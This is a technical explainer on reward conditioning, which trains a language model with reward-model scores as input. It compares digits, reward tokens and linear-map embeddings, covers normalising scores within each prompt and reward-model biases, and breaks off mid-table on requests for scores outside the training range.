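# Giving a language model reward-model scores as input: embeddings, virtual tokens and what the model learns from them

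## What it means to give a model a reward score as input

A reward model is a neural network, trained on human preferences, that assigns a single number, the score, to a prompt and response. Developers mostly use scores to train a language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In reward conditioning, the language model instead receives the score as part of its input. It learns which kinds of text go with which scores, and can then be asked for text with a chosen score, usually a high one. Researchers have tried this on language models since about 2022, mostly on small ones, after earlier work with game-playing programs and simulated robots.

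Take an invented example. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the training text holds two answers to it. A reward model gives the better answer 1.4 and the worse one −0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on this text would teach the language model to give each answer about half the time. Reward conditioning uses the same two answers and adds the score to the input:

| Input | Text the model learns to predict |
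|---|---|
| Score: 1.4. Why is the sky blue? | Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches the eye from all over the sky. |
| Score: −0.8. Why is the sky blue? | It reflects the sea. |

The two inputs now differ, so the model no longer has to split its probability between the answers. After training, a user who wants the better sort of answer puts "Score: 1.4" in front of a question that isn't in the training text. The method is useful only if the model has learned something general about what makes an answer score 1.4.

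Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train models on nearly this format in *Rewards-in-Context*. Their template puts the scores, rounded to one decimal place, between the prompt and the response, and a text marker before each score identifies its reward model.

### Tokens, embeddings and reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

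The network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model released by Salesforce (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, and each embedding has 1,280 entries.

After that first step, the model computes only with vectors, and a vector in the input need not stand for a word. One that doesn't is called a virtual token, and a sequence of trainable virtual tokens placed before a prompt is called a soft prompt. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives the standard recipe, which puts vectors of the same width as token embeddings before the prompt's embeddings and trains only those vectors. The paper uses soft prompts to push a model towards different styles of mathematical reasoning, not to carry scores, but a vector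 computed from a score can go in the same position.

A model can therefore receive a score as ordinary digits, as in the table above, or as a reward token, a new vocabulary entry that stands for a range of scores, as in *Quark* (2022). A small added layer can also turn the score directly into a vector, as an open-source library does for GPT-2.

Reward models are themselves usually adapted language models. In the most common design, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, a small linear layer takes the network's internal vector at the last token and turns it into one number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person preferred one of the two. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimises

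$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's actual choice. Only the difference between the scores enters. Add 10 to both and the loss does not change, so a score of 1.4 has no meaning alone, only beside other scores from the same reward model.

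### The training objective

Written out, reward conditioning looks for

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid x,\, r\big), \qquad r = r(x,y).$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training examples, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response to it, $r$ is the score that the reward model gave to that pair, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the language model. $p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ is the probability that the language model gives to the response when its input holds both the prompt and the score. Since the model works token by token, the logarithm breaks up into a sum,

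$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, r, y_{<i}),$$

with $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the response and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. This is ordinary next-token training with one more item in the input. Yang and colleagues use the same formula with several scores in place of one.

No term in this objective favours high scores. A model that produces "It reflects the sea" when the input score is −0.8 is behaving as trained. The preference for good text enters only after training, when somebody chooses which score to request.

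The score is also a constant. The reward model computes it once, before training starts, and the language model does not have to generate text while it learns from a fixed collection. Most of the reduction in compute comes from this. Yang and colleagues report that their method needed only around 10% of the GPU hours of a reinforcement-learning baseline that handles several rewards, including the hours for a later stage in which the model generates new text.

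One can also keep the score in the input but change the loss. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) puts an instruction of the form "generate responses of score g" in the system prompt and trains on pairs of better and worse responses judged against that goal. At generation, it sets g to the highest value on the scale, for instance 10. This is still reward conditioning in the broad sense, since the score is an input, but the log-probability objective above is simpler and more common.

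Giving a model a reward score as input has no settled name in the literature. Closely related methods are called "upside-down reinforcement learning", "return-conditioned supervised learning" and "conditional training", and *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) groups the language-model versions under "preference-conditioned fine-tuning".

### Four uses of a score

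The same reward-model score can be used in four ways, which are easy to confuse because papers describe all four as "using the reward".

The first job is to weight training updates, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that response by an amount that depends on the score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls training with scalar rewards the most extensively studied strategy in the field. In the usual form the objective is to maximise the average of

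$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy of the model and $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty, the term that keeps the new probabilities near the old ones. The score appears in the formula but never in the model's input. What comes out is a model with a single way of behaving, pushed towards high scores. Its user cannot ask it for a −0.8.

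Another way to use a score is to train only on the highest-scoring data. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared this with giving the score as input, though on recorded behaviour of simulated robots. The score there was the return, meaning the total reward that the robot went on to collect. One dataset contains a half-trained agent's attempts to make a simulated cheetah run. On a scale where an expert gets 100, a model that imitated all the attempts without knowing their returns got 4.3. A model that imitated only the best 10% got 40.8, and Decision Transformer, which trained on all the attempts with the return as an input, got 36.6.

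On this dataset, giving the model the score as input recovered most of the gain from filtering, but filtering was still slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right cut-off for filtering in advance and that finding it takes trial runs in the environment. That is a fair objection, although score-as-input also requires choosing which score to request. The clearer advantage of score-as-input is that the model also sees low-scoring responses, correctly labelled, and learns how they differ from high-scoring ones. Yang and colleagues list this among their reasons for using it.

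The third use leaves the language model alone and intervenes while it generates. In Deng and Raffel (2023), *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, the language model proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens, a small reward model scores the text as it would stand after each of them, and the program draws the next token from

$$\text{softmax}(z + \beta\rho),$$

where $z$ holds the language model's raw preferences for the $k$ tokens, $\rho$ holds the $k$ rewards, each between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in RLHF.) Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. If $\beta$ is 4 and one candidate's reward is 0.5 above another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

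The drawback is that a reward model must run at every step and be able to judge unfinished sentences. Deng and Raffel report that using GPT-2 Small as the reward model raises the computation needed for generation to 3.4 times the normal amount for GPT-2 Large, but to only 1.03 times for the much bigger LLaMA 65B.

Score-as-input, or reward conditioning, is the fourth use. It trains one network to give the probability of a text given an attribute directly. Many decoding-time steering methods instead use Bayes' rule, by which this probability is proportional to the probability of the text times the probability of the attribute given the text. They compute the two factors separately and multiply them during generation. Reward conditioning doesn't need to run a reward model at generation, but if the network has learned the relation badly, there is no second model to correct it.

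Real systems combine these approaches. After a first round of training, Yang and colleagues have the model write new responses with high scores requested in the input. They discard the responses that fall short on every score, then continue training on the rest, with those responses' scores in the input.

### A score is not a preference weight

Using several reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, introduces preference weights in addition to scores. A score measures how good a given text is on one quality, while a preference weight is how much a given user cares about that quality compared with the others. Weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1, but scores have no such restriction.

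A reward score and a reward weight can look alike in a prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on prompts that begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The percentages set the weights in the reward, which is 0.8 times the harmlessness score plus 0.2 times the helpfulness score. In a reward-conditioned prompt, "Harmlessness: 0.8" would instead specify a response that the harmlessness model scores at 0.8, which might be excellent or mediocre depending on that model's scale.

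Supervised training needs a label for each example, and an existing response comes with scores but not a user's weights, so Yang and colleagues condition on scores. They then need a rule to convert a user's weights into requested scores. The obvious rule is linear interpolation, which maps a weight of 0 to the lowest score in the training data and a weight of 1 to the highest.

Suppose both scores run from −2 to 3. If a user cares equally about the two qualities, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the linear rule sets both requested scores to 0.5, the middle of the range, even though the user wants both to be high. Yang and colleagues found that the linear rule usually lowers quality without any benefit, and they settled on a rule that requests the maximum score for every quality whose weight is at least an equal share. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the requested scores are 3 and 3. With weights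 of 0.8 and 0.2, they are 3 and 0, compared with 2 and −1 under the linear rule.

Lee and colleagues object that any such scheme requires knowing the range of each reward in advance. Their method avoids this requirement but gives up supervised training, which takes little compute.

### Where the idea came from

Giving a model a reward score as input combines two lines of work, both of which produced their first well-known papers in 2019. In language modelling, Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on text that began with control codes, short labels such as "Wikipedia" or "Horror", so that a user could choose the kind of text by choosing the label. The objective was the one above, with a code $c$ in place of $r$. A code could also be a number. After "Reviews", a user could add "Rating: 5.0" or "Rating: 1.0" to get a very positive or very negative product review. These ratings came with the training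 text and apply to the product rather than the writing, so a one-star review can be very well written.

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving an agent rewards as input, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of training it to predict them. The training examples come from what the agent has already done. Its actions between any two moments earned some amount of reward, so they are a correct example of how to earn that amount in that time. By Schmidhuber's count, a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples. Scoring existing text with a reward model similarly turns the text into an example of how to write something that gets that score.

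Decision Transformer joined the two lines in 2021 by running the method on the GPT architecture. A learned linear layer turns the desired return into an embedding, which goes into the sequence before the state and the action. After every action, the program subtracts the reward just received from the return still to come. In the simplest demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph. When they requested the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths.

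The idea soon spread to language models. Quark introduced reward tokens in 2022, and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used scores during pretraining. Keeping track of the score is simpler with text, because a response normally gets one score when it is complete and the requested score can stay the same throughout.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits return conditioning rather than the transformer for most of Decision Transformer's success, since a much smaller network without a transformer did about as well on most tasks. But it also warns that return-conditioned methods can miss the best policy where chance plays a large part. For example, the highest returns in a lottery go to people who bought tickets, so a model that imitates high returns will buy tickets. Text may largely avoid this weakness when the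 model writes a single response, because the same reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Chance matters more in long conversations and tool use, where the model doesn't control the replies it receives.

The method has not become a standard way to train language models. In early 2025, *Scaling Multimodal Search and Recommendation with Small Language Models* (2025) described upside-down reinforcement learning as little explored for language models. Robotics researchers have adopted it more recently. The robot-control model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) receives a yes-or-no input indicating whether an action was better than expected. According to *ExToken* (2026), the appeal is that the robot's own imperfect attempts become usable training data without the policy-gradient updates of ordinary reinforcement learning. The same reasoning would apply equally well to text.

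## Scoring the training text and putting the scores on a usable scale

Before training a reward-conditioned model, a developer has to score the training text. This requires choosing how much text each score covers, what produces the scores, and how to turn them into labels the language model can learn from. The raw output of a reward model is usually a bad label because of how reward models learn.

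### How much text gets one score

A single score is fine for a short response. But a long document can be harmless apart from one insult, and a single score can't show the language model where the insult is.

Korbak and colleagues therefore split their pretraining documents into sentences, and their Python files into lines, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each piece. They report that this worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, as CTRL had done. Sentences also suited their toxicity classifier, which was trained mostly on short comments. However, splitting the text loses context, and whether a line of Python breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it.

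Reasoning tasks allow even finer units. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether a solution will end in the right answer, and process reward models, which mark each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome model learns only from final answers, so it can give a high score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Step scores are better at detecting bad reasoning but can be poorly calibrated as probabilities. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that recalibration reduced the calibration error overall, except where the scores were already good.

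The developer can score each turn of a conversation or the whole conversation, called a trajectory. If a conversation ends well, a trajectory score also gives a high label to any poor replies in it. Turn scores avoid that, but they can undervalue a clarifying question that only helps two replies later. As a compromise, Decision Transformer labels each step with the reward still to come.

### Choosing the rater

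Korbak and colleagues used three raters, none trained on pairs of responses. One was a classifier that gives the probability that a comment is toxic. The other two were programs, one that counts pieces of personal information and one that counts violations of the Python style guide. Zero violations means the same thing in any document, so one cut-off could be used for the whole collection.

General helpfulness has no such checker. The usual choice is a reward model trained on pairs, and the main alternative is a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both. The conventional one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but that model failed as a starting point for the generative one, which needed a model already trained to reason. Writing a critique of every training example takes a lot of compute, and Lambert notes that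 generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. Their advantage here is that the instructions can define a common scale, so a 7 is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt.

### Keeping the bad examples

Low-scoring text stays in the training set. Korbak and colleagues argue that removing all undesirable text wastes scarce data and makes the rest less diverse, which can make the model less robust. Reward conditioning also needs low-scoring examples to contrast with high-scoring ones.

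Ideally, the training data includes several answers of different quality to each prompt. If the good answers are all about cooking and the bad ones all about tax law, a model can treat the score as a topic label. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of sentences unlabeled, which slightly improved the model's general capabilities, probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the special tokens.

### Why raw scores mislead

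Reward models learn only from score differences, and the two answers in each pair share a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, spell out what follows. If a reward model $r$ fits the preference data, then so does

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt alone. More data doesn't help. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, put it, comparisons identify the reward only up to such a shift.

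A sports league has a milder version of this problem. If enough teams play one another, the results determine the ratings up to one additive constant, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes by making the ratings sum to zero. Answers to different prompts are normally never compared, so each prompt has its own free constant, like a separate league.

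Suppose a reward model gives three answers to prompt A the scores 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9, and three answers to prompt B the scores −1.2, −0.8 and 0.1. The median of all six is 1.6. If the developer labels everything above the median "high" and the rest "low", all of A is high and all of B is low. The label now repeats what the prompt already shows. For a model $p$ that has the prompt in its input,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{label}) = p(y \mid x),$$

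so the label carries no information about which answer follows. A user who later requests "high" on a prompt like B also gives the model a combination that never occurred in training.

Adding 4 to every score for prompt B gives 2.8, 3.2 and 4.1. The reward model's prediction for every pair is unchanged, but the median is now 3.3, and the labels become low, high, high for A and low, low, high for B. These labels aren't worth training on because they depend on an arbitrary constant.

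RLHF doesn't have this problem. Its ideal solution weights each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the weights for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. A reward model can therefore work well in RLHF and still produce useless labels when a developer pools its scores across prompts.

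Real offsets are probably less arbitrary than this, because one network scores every prompt. Prompt B may be harder, so that all its answers really are worse. But comparisons within prompts can't separate a real difference in quality from a meaningless offset.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during reward-model training by adding a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)$, which pulls each pair's average score towards zero. This sets the constant by convention and discards real differences between prompts. Comparing answers across prompts could preserve those differences, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean as a remedy for other purposes, but this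 doesn't help here if the mean covers all prompts, because it moves A and B together.

### Normalising within each prompt

With an existing reward model, the simplest remedy is to compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Here are the six answers again:

| Answer | Raw score | Pooled median cut | Minus prompt mean | Standardised within prompt | Rank within prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
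| A1 | 3.1 | High | −0.37 | −1.11 | 0.17 |
| A2 | 3.4 | High | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| A3 | 3.9 | High | 0.43 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| B1 | −1.2 | Low | −0.57 | −1.04 | 0.17 |
| B2 | −0.8 | Low | −0.17 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| B3 | 0.1 | Low | 0.73 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Subtracting the prompt's mean score removes the offset and keeps the gaps between responses, which correspond to predicted preferences. A3 scores 0.8 above A1, so the reward model predicts that people would choose A3 over A1 69% of the time. B3 scores 1.3 above B1, which corresponds to 79%. Standardising also divides by the prompt's standard deviation, which nearly erases the difference between these two gaps. It can also turn noise into widely separated labels, as when scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

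However, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people prefer one answer to the other, which isn't the same as how much better it is. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves that when people's preferences don't fit the pairwise model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison.

Ranking drops the gaps altogether. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define a "calibrated reward" as the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that a given answer beats, with ties counting half:

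$$C_r(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big).$$

Here $z$ is an answer drawn from the base model. The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not change under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. If ties are negligible, the base model's answers are spread evenly over this range for every prompt, so the label carries no information about the prompt. Reward conditioning needs this property, although Balashankar and colleagues built the measure for RLHF.

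The measure needs several answers per prompt. Many datasets have only one, but a developer can generate the rest. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, estimate nearly the same quantity from a fixed bank of responses, generated once and reused across training runs. The rank then depends on which model generated the responses. If an expert's answer beats everything a weak model wrote, it gets a 1 however good it is.

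### Outliers, bands and thresholds

The choice of scale matters most for unusual scores. Suppose one prompt has ten answers, nine of which score from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, while the tenth scores 5.0.

| Scale, applied within the prompt | Label for 5.0 | Label for 0.4 | Label for −0.4 | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | 2.96 | −0.07 | −0.59 | The prompt's average and spread |
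| Ranking | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | The size of every gap |
| Five quantiles | Band 5 | Band 5 | Band 1 | The gaps, and the order within a band |
| Threshold at the median | High | High | Low | Everything except the side of the cut |

If the tenth answer is outstanding, only standardising gives it a label far above the rest. But the outlier also pushes the labels of the other nine closer together, when they would have run from −1.55 to 1.55 without it. Even the second-best answer gets a below-average label.

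If the 5.0 is a mistake by the reward model, standardising is the worst option, because the mistake becomes one of the few examples of a very high score, and users will later request very high scores. Ranking limits the damage, and bands reduce it further by grouping the mistake with ordinary good answers, though they dilute the effect of a rare excellent answer just as much. For labels from a single imperfect reward model, ranking or bands look like the safer default.

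Bands also guarantee plenty of examples for each label, which continuous scores do not. Quark uses five quantiles. Quantiles computed over all prompts together have the same flaw as the pooled median, so the developer should compute them within each prompt or from normalised scores.

A fixed threshold is the right scale when the score has an absolute meaning, though it is also the crudest. Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at zero for personal information and code style, so a single violation made a piece of text "bad". For toxicity they set it at a probability of about 0.0006, so a sentence only slightly above it got the same label as an obvious slur.

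### Several scores for each example

A single score merges qualities that users may want to control separately. For example, a response can be safe but unhelpful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

Scores for different attributes needn't share a scale. Ranking the responses to each prompt suits helpfulness, but it can be dangerous for harmlessness. If a prompt asks for a threatening letter and every sampled response is a threat, ranking labels the mildest threat "high" for harmlessness, whereas a classifier with a fixed threshold labels them all "low". Length needs no rater or offset correction, because a token count means the same thing on every prompt.

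Correlations between scores affect how many training examples each combination of scores has. With 1,000 responses and five bands for each of two scores, there are 25 combinations. If the scores are unrelated, each combination has about 40 examples. If the more helpful responses tend to be less harmless, the combination most users want, top helpfulness with top harmlessness, might have only a handful. A third score with five bands makes 125 combinations, with an average of eight examples each. Continuous scores have the same gaps in coverage, but the gaps are harder to notice.

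### Reward-model biases as label errors

Normalising within prompts removes errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally. It leaves errors that favour one answer over another, and recent tests find many of these. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art.

Length is the best-known bias, but its direction now varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues compared wrong and correct answers to grade-school maths problems in concise versions of about 171 words and wordy versions of about 477. An older reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A developer therefore has to measure how scores relate to length in the reward model being used,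 and can't assume that high labels mean long text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this with counts of characters and paragraph breaks.

Hedging had a more consistent effect. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Using these models to score training text would therefore label honest uncertainty as low quality.

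Fein and colleagues then took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models gave the highest score to a response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate was 31% for the model that led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models, so a high rank there does not prevent this error.

Other errors vary from one reward model to the next. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. The models tended to overvalue common words and undervalue references to some identity groups. One-word answers are an artificial test, but Eisenstein and colleagues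 (2023) found similar disagreement on ordinary text. Their reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, yet two with different random seeds for pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Averaging several reward models reduces this kind of error, provided the developer first removes each one's prompt offsets, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

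Some biases can be corrected before labelling. Fein and colleagues find the direction in a reward model's internal vectors that separates, for example, hedged from direct answers, and remove it before the model computes the score. This reduced the length and hedging biases and kept average accuracy on RewardBench 2 within a point of the original 70.1%. It did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

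Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The responses got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. Reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores much more strongly than labelling existing text does, so the effect on labels may be smaller. Still, none of the 30 published bias corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. After correcting scores for length, a developer should therefore compare the high-scoring and low-scoring text again, for confidence and agreement with the user as well as for length.

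## Turning a score into an input embedding

Once the text is labeled with scores, the developer must choose whether to input each score as a vector computed from the number, as a reward token or as digits.

### A linear map from score to vector

The direct method is a learned linear map,

$$e = r\,w + b,$$

where $r$ is the score, $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $e$ is the virtual token that goes into the input. If token embeddings have 1,024 entries, $w$ and $b$ have 1,024 entries each, so the map adds 2,048 parameters to the model.

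For example, with three entries instead of 1,024, suppose training gives $w = (0.2, -0.1, 0)$ and $b = (0.1, 0.3, -0.2)$. A score of 1.4 becomes $(0.38, 0.16, -0.2)$, and a score of −0.8 becomes $(-0.06, 0.38, -0.2)$. These entries have no fixed meaning. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ together with the layers that use $e$, so that $e$ helps the model predict the response.

James Chua wrote a library that does this for GPT-2 and GPT-J, two openly available language models. He announced it in a 2023 forum post, *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, when it could already train GPT-2 on a fixed collection of scored text. When a reader commented that the "embedding" of the score was hard to follow, Chua answered that it is just a linear function, as in Decision Transformer, and that shifting the positions, attention masks and labels had been more annoying.

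That part is annoying because several lists run parallel to the input, and the extra vector makes the input one place longer. The attention mask marks which positions the model may use (1) and which are only padding (0). The position numbers encode word order. The labels are the tokens that the model should predict. Here is a short invented example, with the score at the front and one place of padding at the end:

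| Position | Input vector | Attention mask | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.4w + b$ | 1 | None |
| 1 | "Why" | 1 | None |
| 2 | "blue" | 1 | None |
| 3 | "?" | 1 | None |
| 4 | "Air" | 1 | "Air" |
| 5 | "scatters" | 1 | "scatters" |
| 6 | "light" | 1 | "light" |
| – | Padding | 0 | None |

By convention, the training code compares each label with the prediction from the row above, so the model predicts "Air" at the question mark, after processing the score and the whole prompt. The virtual token has no label because it isn't in the vocabulary, so the model can't predict it. The prompt tokens have no labels because the objective covers only the response.

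In pseudocode, for one example whose text has length T:

```
e      = linear(r)                        # one number in, 1,024 out
x      = concat(e, token_embedding(ids))  # length T + 1
mask   = concat(1, mask)                  # the text may attend to e
pos    = cumulative_sum(mask) - 1         # e is 0, first token is 1
labels = concat(IGNORE, labels)           # nothing to predict at e
loss   = model(x, mask, pos, labels)
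```

To generate text, the program computes $e$ from the requested score, supplies it once along with the prompt, and then draws tokens as usual.

Chua suggests two possible advantages over discrete "good" and "bad" tokens. A user could request a score higher than any in the training data, as Chen and colleagues did with Decision Transformer. Training might also be more efficient, because sorting scores into bands discards information. Chua presents both as untested, asking whether a higher request would give a better result and describing the efficiency gain as "yet to be empirically shown".

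### Reward tokens and digits

Reward tokens need less programming because they are ordinary vocabulary entries, so the existing code extends the mask, positions and labels automatically. The developer adds one row to the embedding table for each score band. Five bands at an embedding width of 1,024 add 5,120 parameters.

The band embeddings have no built-in order. The linear map puts the embedding for a score of 2 halfway between those for 1 and 3, but with bands the model has to learn from the text that band 4 falls between bands 3 and 5. It also learns each band's embedding only from examples in that band, whereas every example helps to train the linear map's $w$ and $b$.

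*MIRO* (2025), which trains an image generator on several reward scores at once, sorts each score into a numbered bin and encodes the bin number with sine and cosine functions, much as many transformers encode word order. A learned layer then maps the result to the width of a text token's embedding. Neighbouring bins have similar encodings, so the input reflects the order of the scores even before training. The same method would work in a language model.

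Writing the score as digits requires no new parameters and no access to the model's embeddings, so it also works through a fine-tuning service that accepts only text. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA, putting a text marker and the standardised score just before each response. In one example, they asked the trained model how to improve time-management skills. It gave a list of sensible tips when the requested score was 5, only a short question in return at 0, and an unrelated instruction to write Python code at −5. Across 160 prompts, human graders found the model's answers about as helpful as those of a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

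The main objection to writing scores as digits is that language models handle numbers badly. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a model conditioned on numerical scores must judge which training examples had scores closest to the requested ones, and that models often struggle with such fine comparisons. They replace the scores with a symbol and compare this method with Yang and colleagues' digit method, using Llama 2 7B. Twelve raters saw answers to five prompts without knowing which method produced each, and UC-MOA received 46 of the 60 votes.

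This result is weak evidence about digits, because UC-MOA changes much more than the notation. Its symbol stands for one of several learned functions that each combine the rewards differently, and each training response gets the index of the function that ranks it highest. In the paper's examples, the index is still a numeral after a marker, but it identifies a function rather than giving a quantity. The comparison also used only five prompts, so one or two weak answers could account for many of the votes.

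Newer models have much less trouble comparing numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight frontier models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models were perfect at sorting lists, finding the largest or smallest number and choosing the interval that contains a number. Scores with one decimal place are easy by comparison. A model must still learn to write text whose quality matches the score, but it has to learn this however the score is represented. The objection probably applies more to small models of Llama 2's generation than to current ones.

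Writing scores as digits can cause tokenization problems. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that, for models that write scores, a tokenizer may split 3.8 into three tokens, while restricting the model to single-digit scores forces it to round to 4. A minus sign can add another token, so good and bad scores would differ in length as well as in value. In *xVal*, Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained to fill in missing numbers used the length of a number's encoding as a clue to its sign and size, and made mistakes on numbers with an unusual length. According to the forum post *[Preprint] Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Chua also warned that numerical rewards need care with the tokenizer. A fixed format with an explicit sign, such as +1.4 and −0.8, avoids most of these problems.

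None of these works compares the three representations with everything else held fixed. The nearest thing is an experiment by Golkar and colleagues on simulated planetary orbits, where small transformers trained from scratch had to infer the size of an orbit from the planets' positions. Three of their number encodings correspond roughly to the three ways of representing a score:

| Number encoding | Closest equivalent for scores | Squared error, familiar values | Squared error, unseen values |
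|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | Score as digits | 0.145 | 0.0041 |
| One token per number | Reward tokens | 0.000007 | 0.0118 |
| One vector, multiplied by the number | Linear map | 0.000051 | 0.00016 |

Separate tokens were the most accurate of these on familiar values, and the continuous vector was by far the best on unseen ones, as one would expect if separate tokens memorise each value and a continuous vector interpolates. The figures are medians of three runs, some of which differed enormously. The models also had to output numbers, whereas a reward-conditioned model only takes them as input. The continuous version had its own output layer for numbers, which may explain part of its advantage.

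The choice probably depends mostly on how finely a user needs to control the score. If only "high" and "low" matter, reward tokens are simple and prevent users from requesting a value the model wasn't trained on. Digits are an easy first attempt with a recent model. The linear map makes most sense when there are many scores and they are reliable enough for small differences to be meaningful.

### What happens to scores outside the training range

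The linear map gives a vector for any number at all. If the training scores stop at 2.5, a user can still request 10, and $e$ will be far out along the same line. But the next layer doesn't receive $e$ as it stands. Many current models first apply root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector $x$ with $d$ entries by the typical size of its entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}.$$

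(Real models also multiply each entry by a learned constant and add a tiny number under the root.) Doubling every entry of $x$ also doubles the denominator, so the result doesn't change. The layer therefore receives only the vector's direction. GPT-2 uses an older version that also subtracts the mean of the entries, but it removes the length in the same way.

If $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, then $e = (r, 1)$, and the angle between $e$ and $w$ has tangent $1/r$. The last column repeats the calculation with $w = (0.1, 0)$.

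| Requested score | Angle to $w$ | Angle to $w$ if $w$ is a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 84.3° |
| 2 | 26.6° | 78.7° |
| 5 | 11.3° | 63.4° |
| 10 | 5.7° | 45° |

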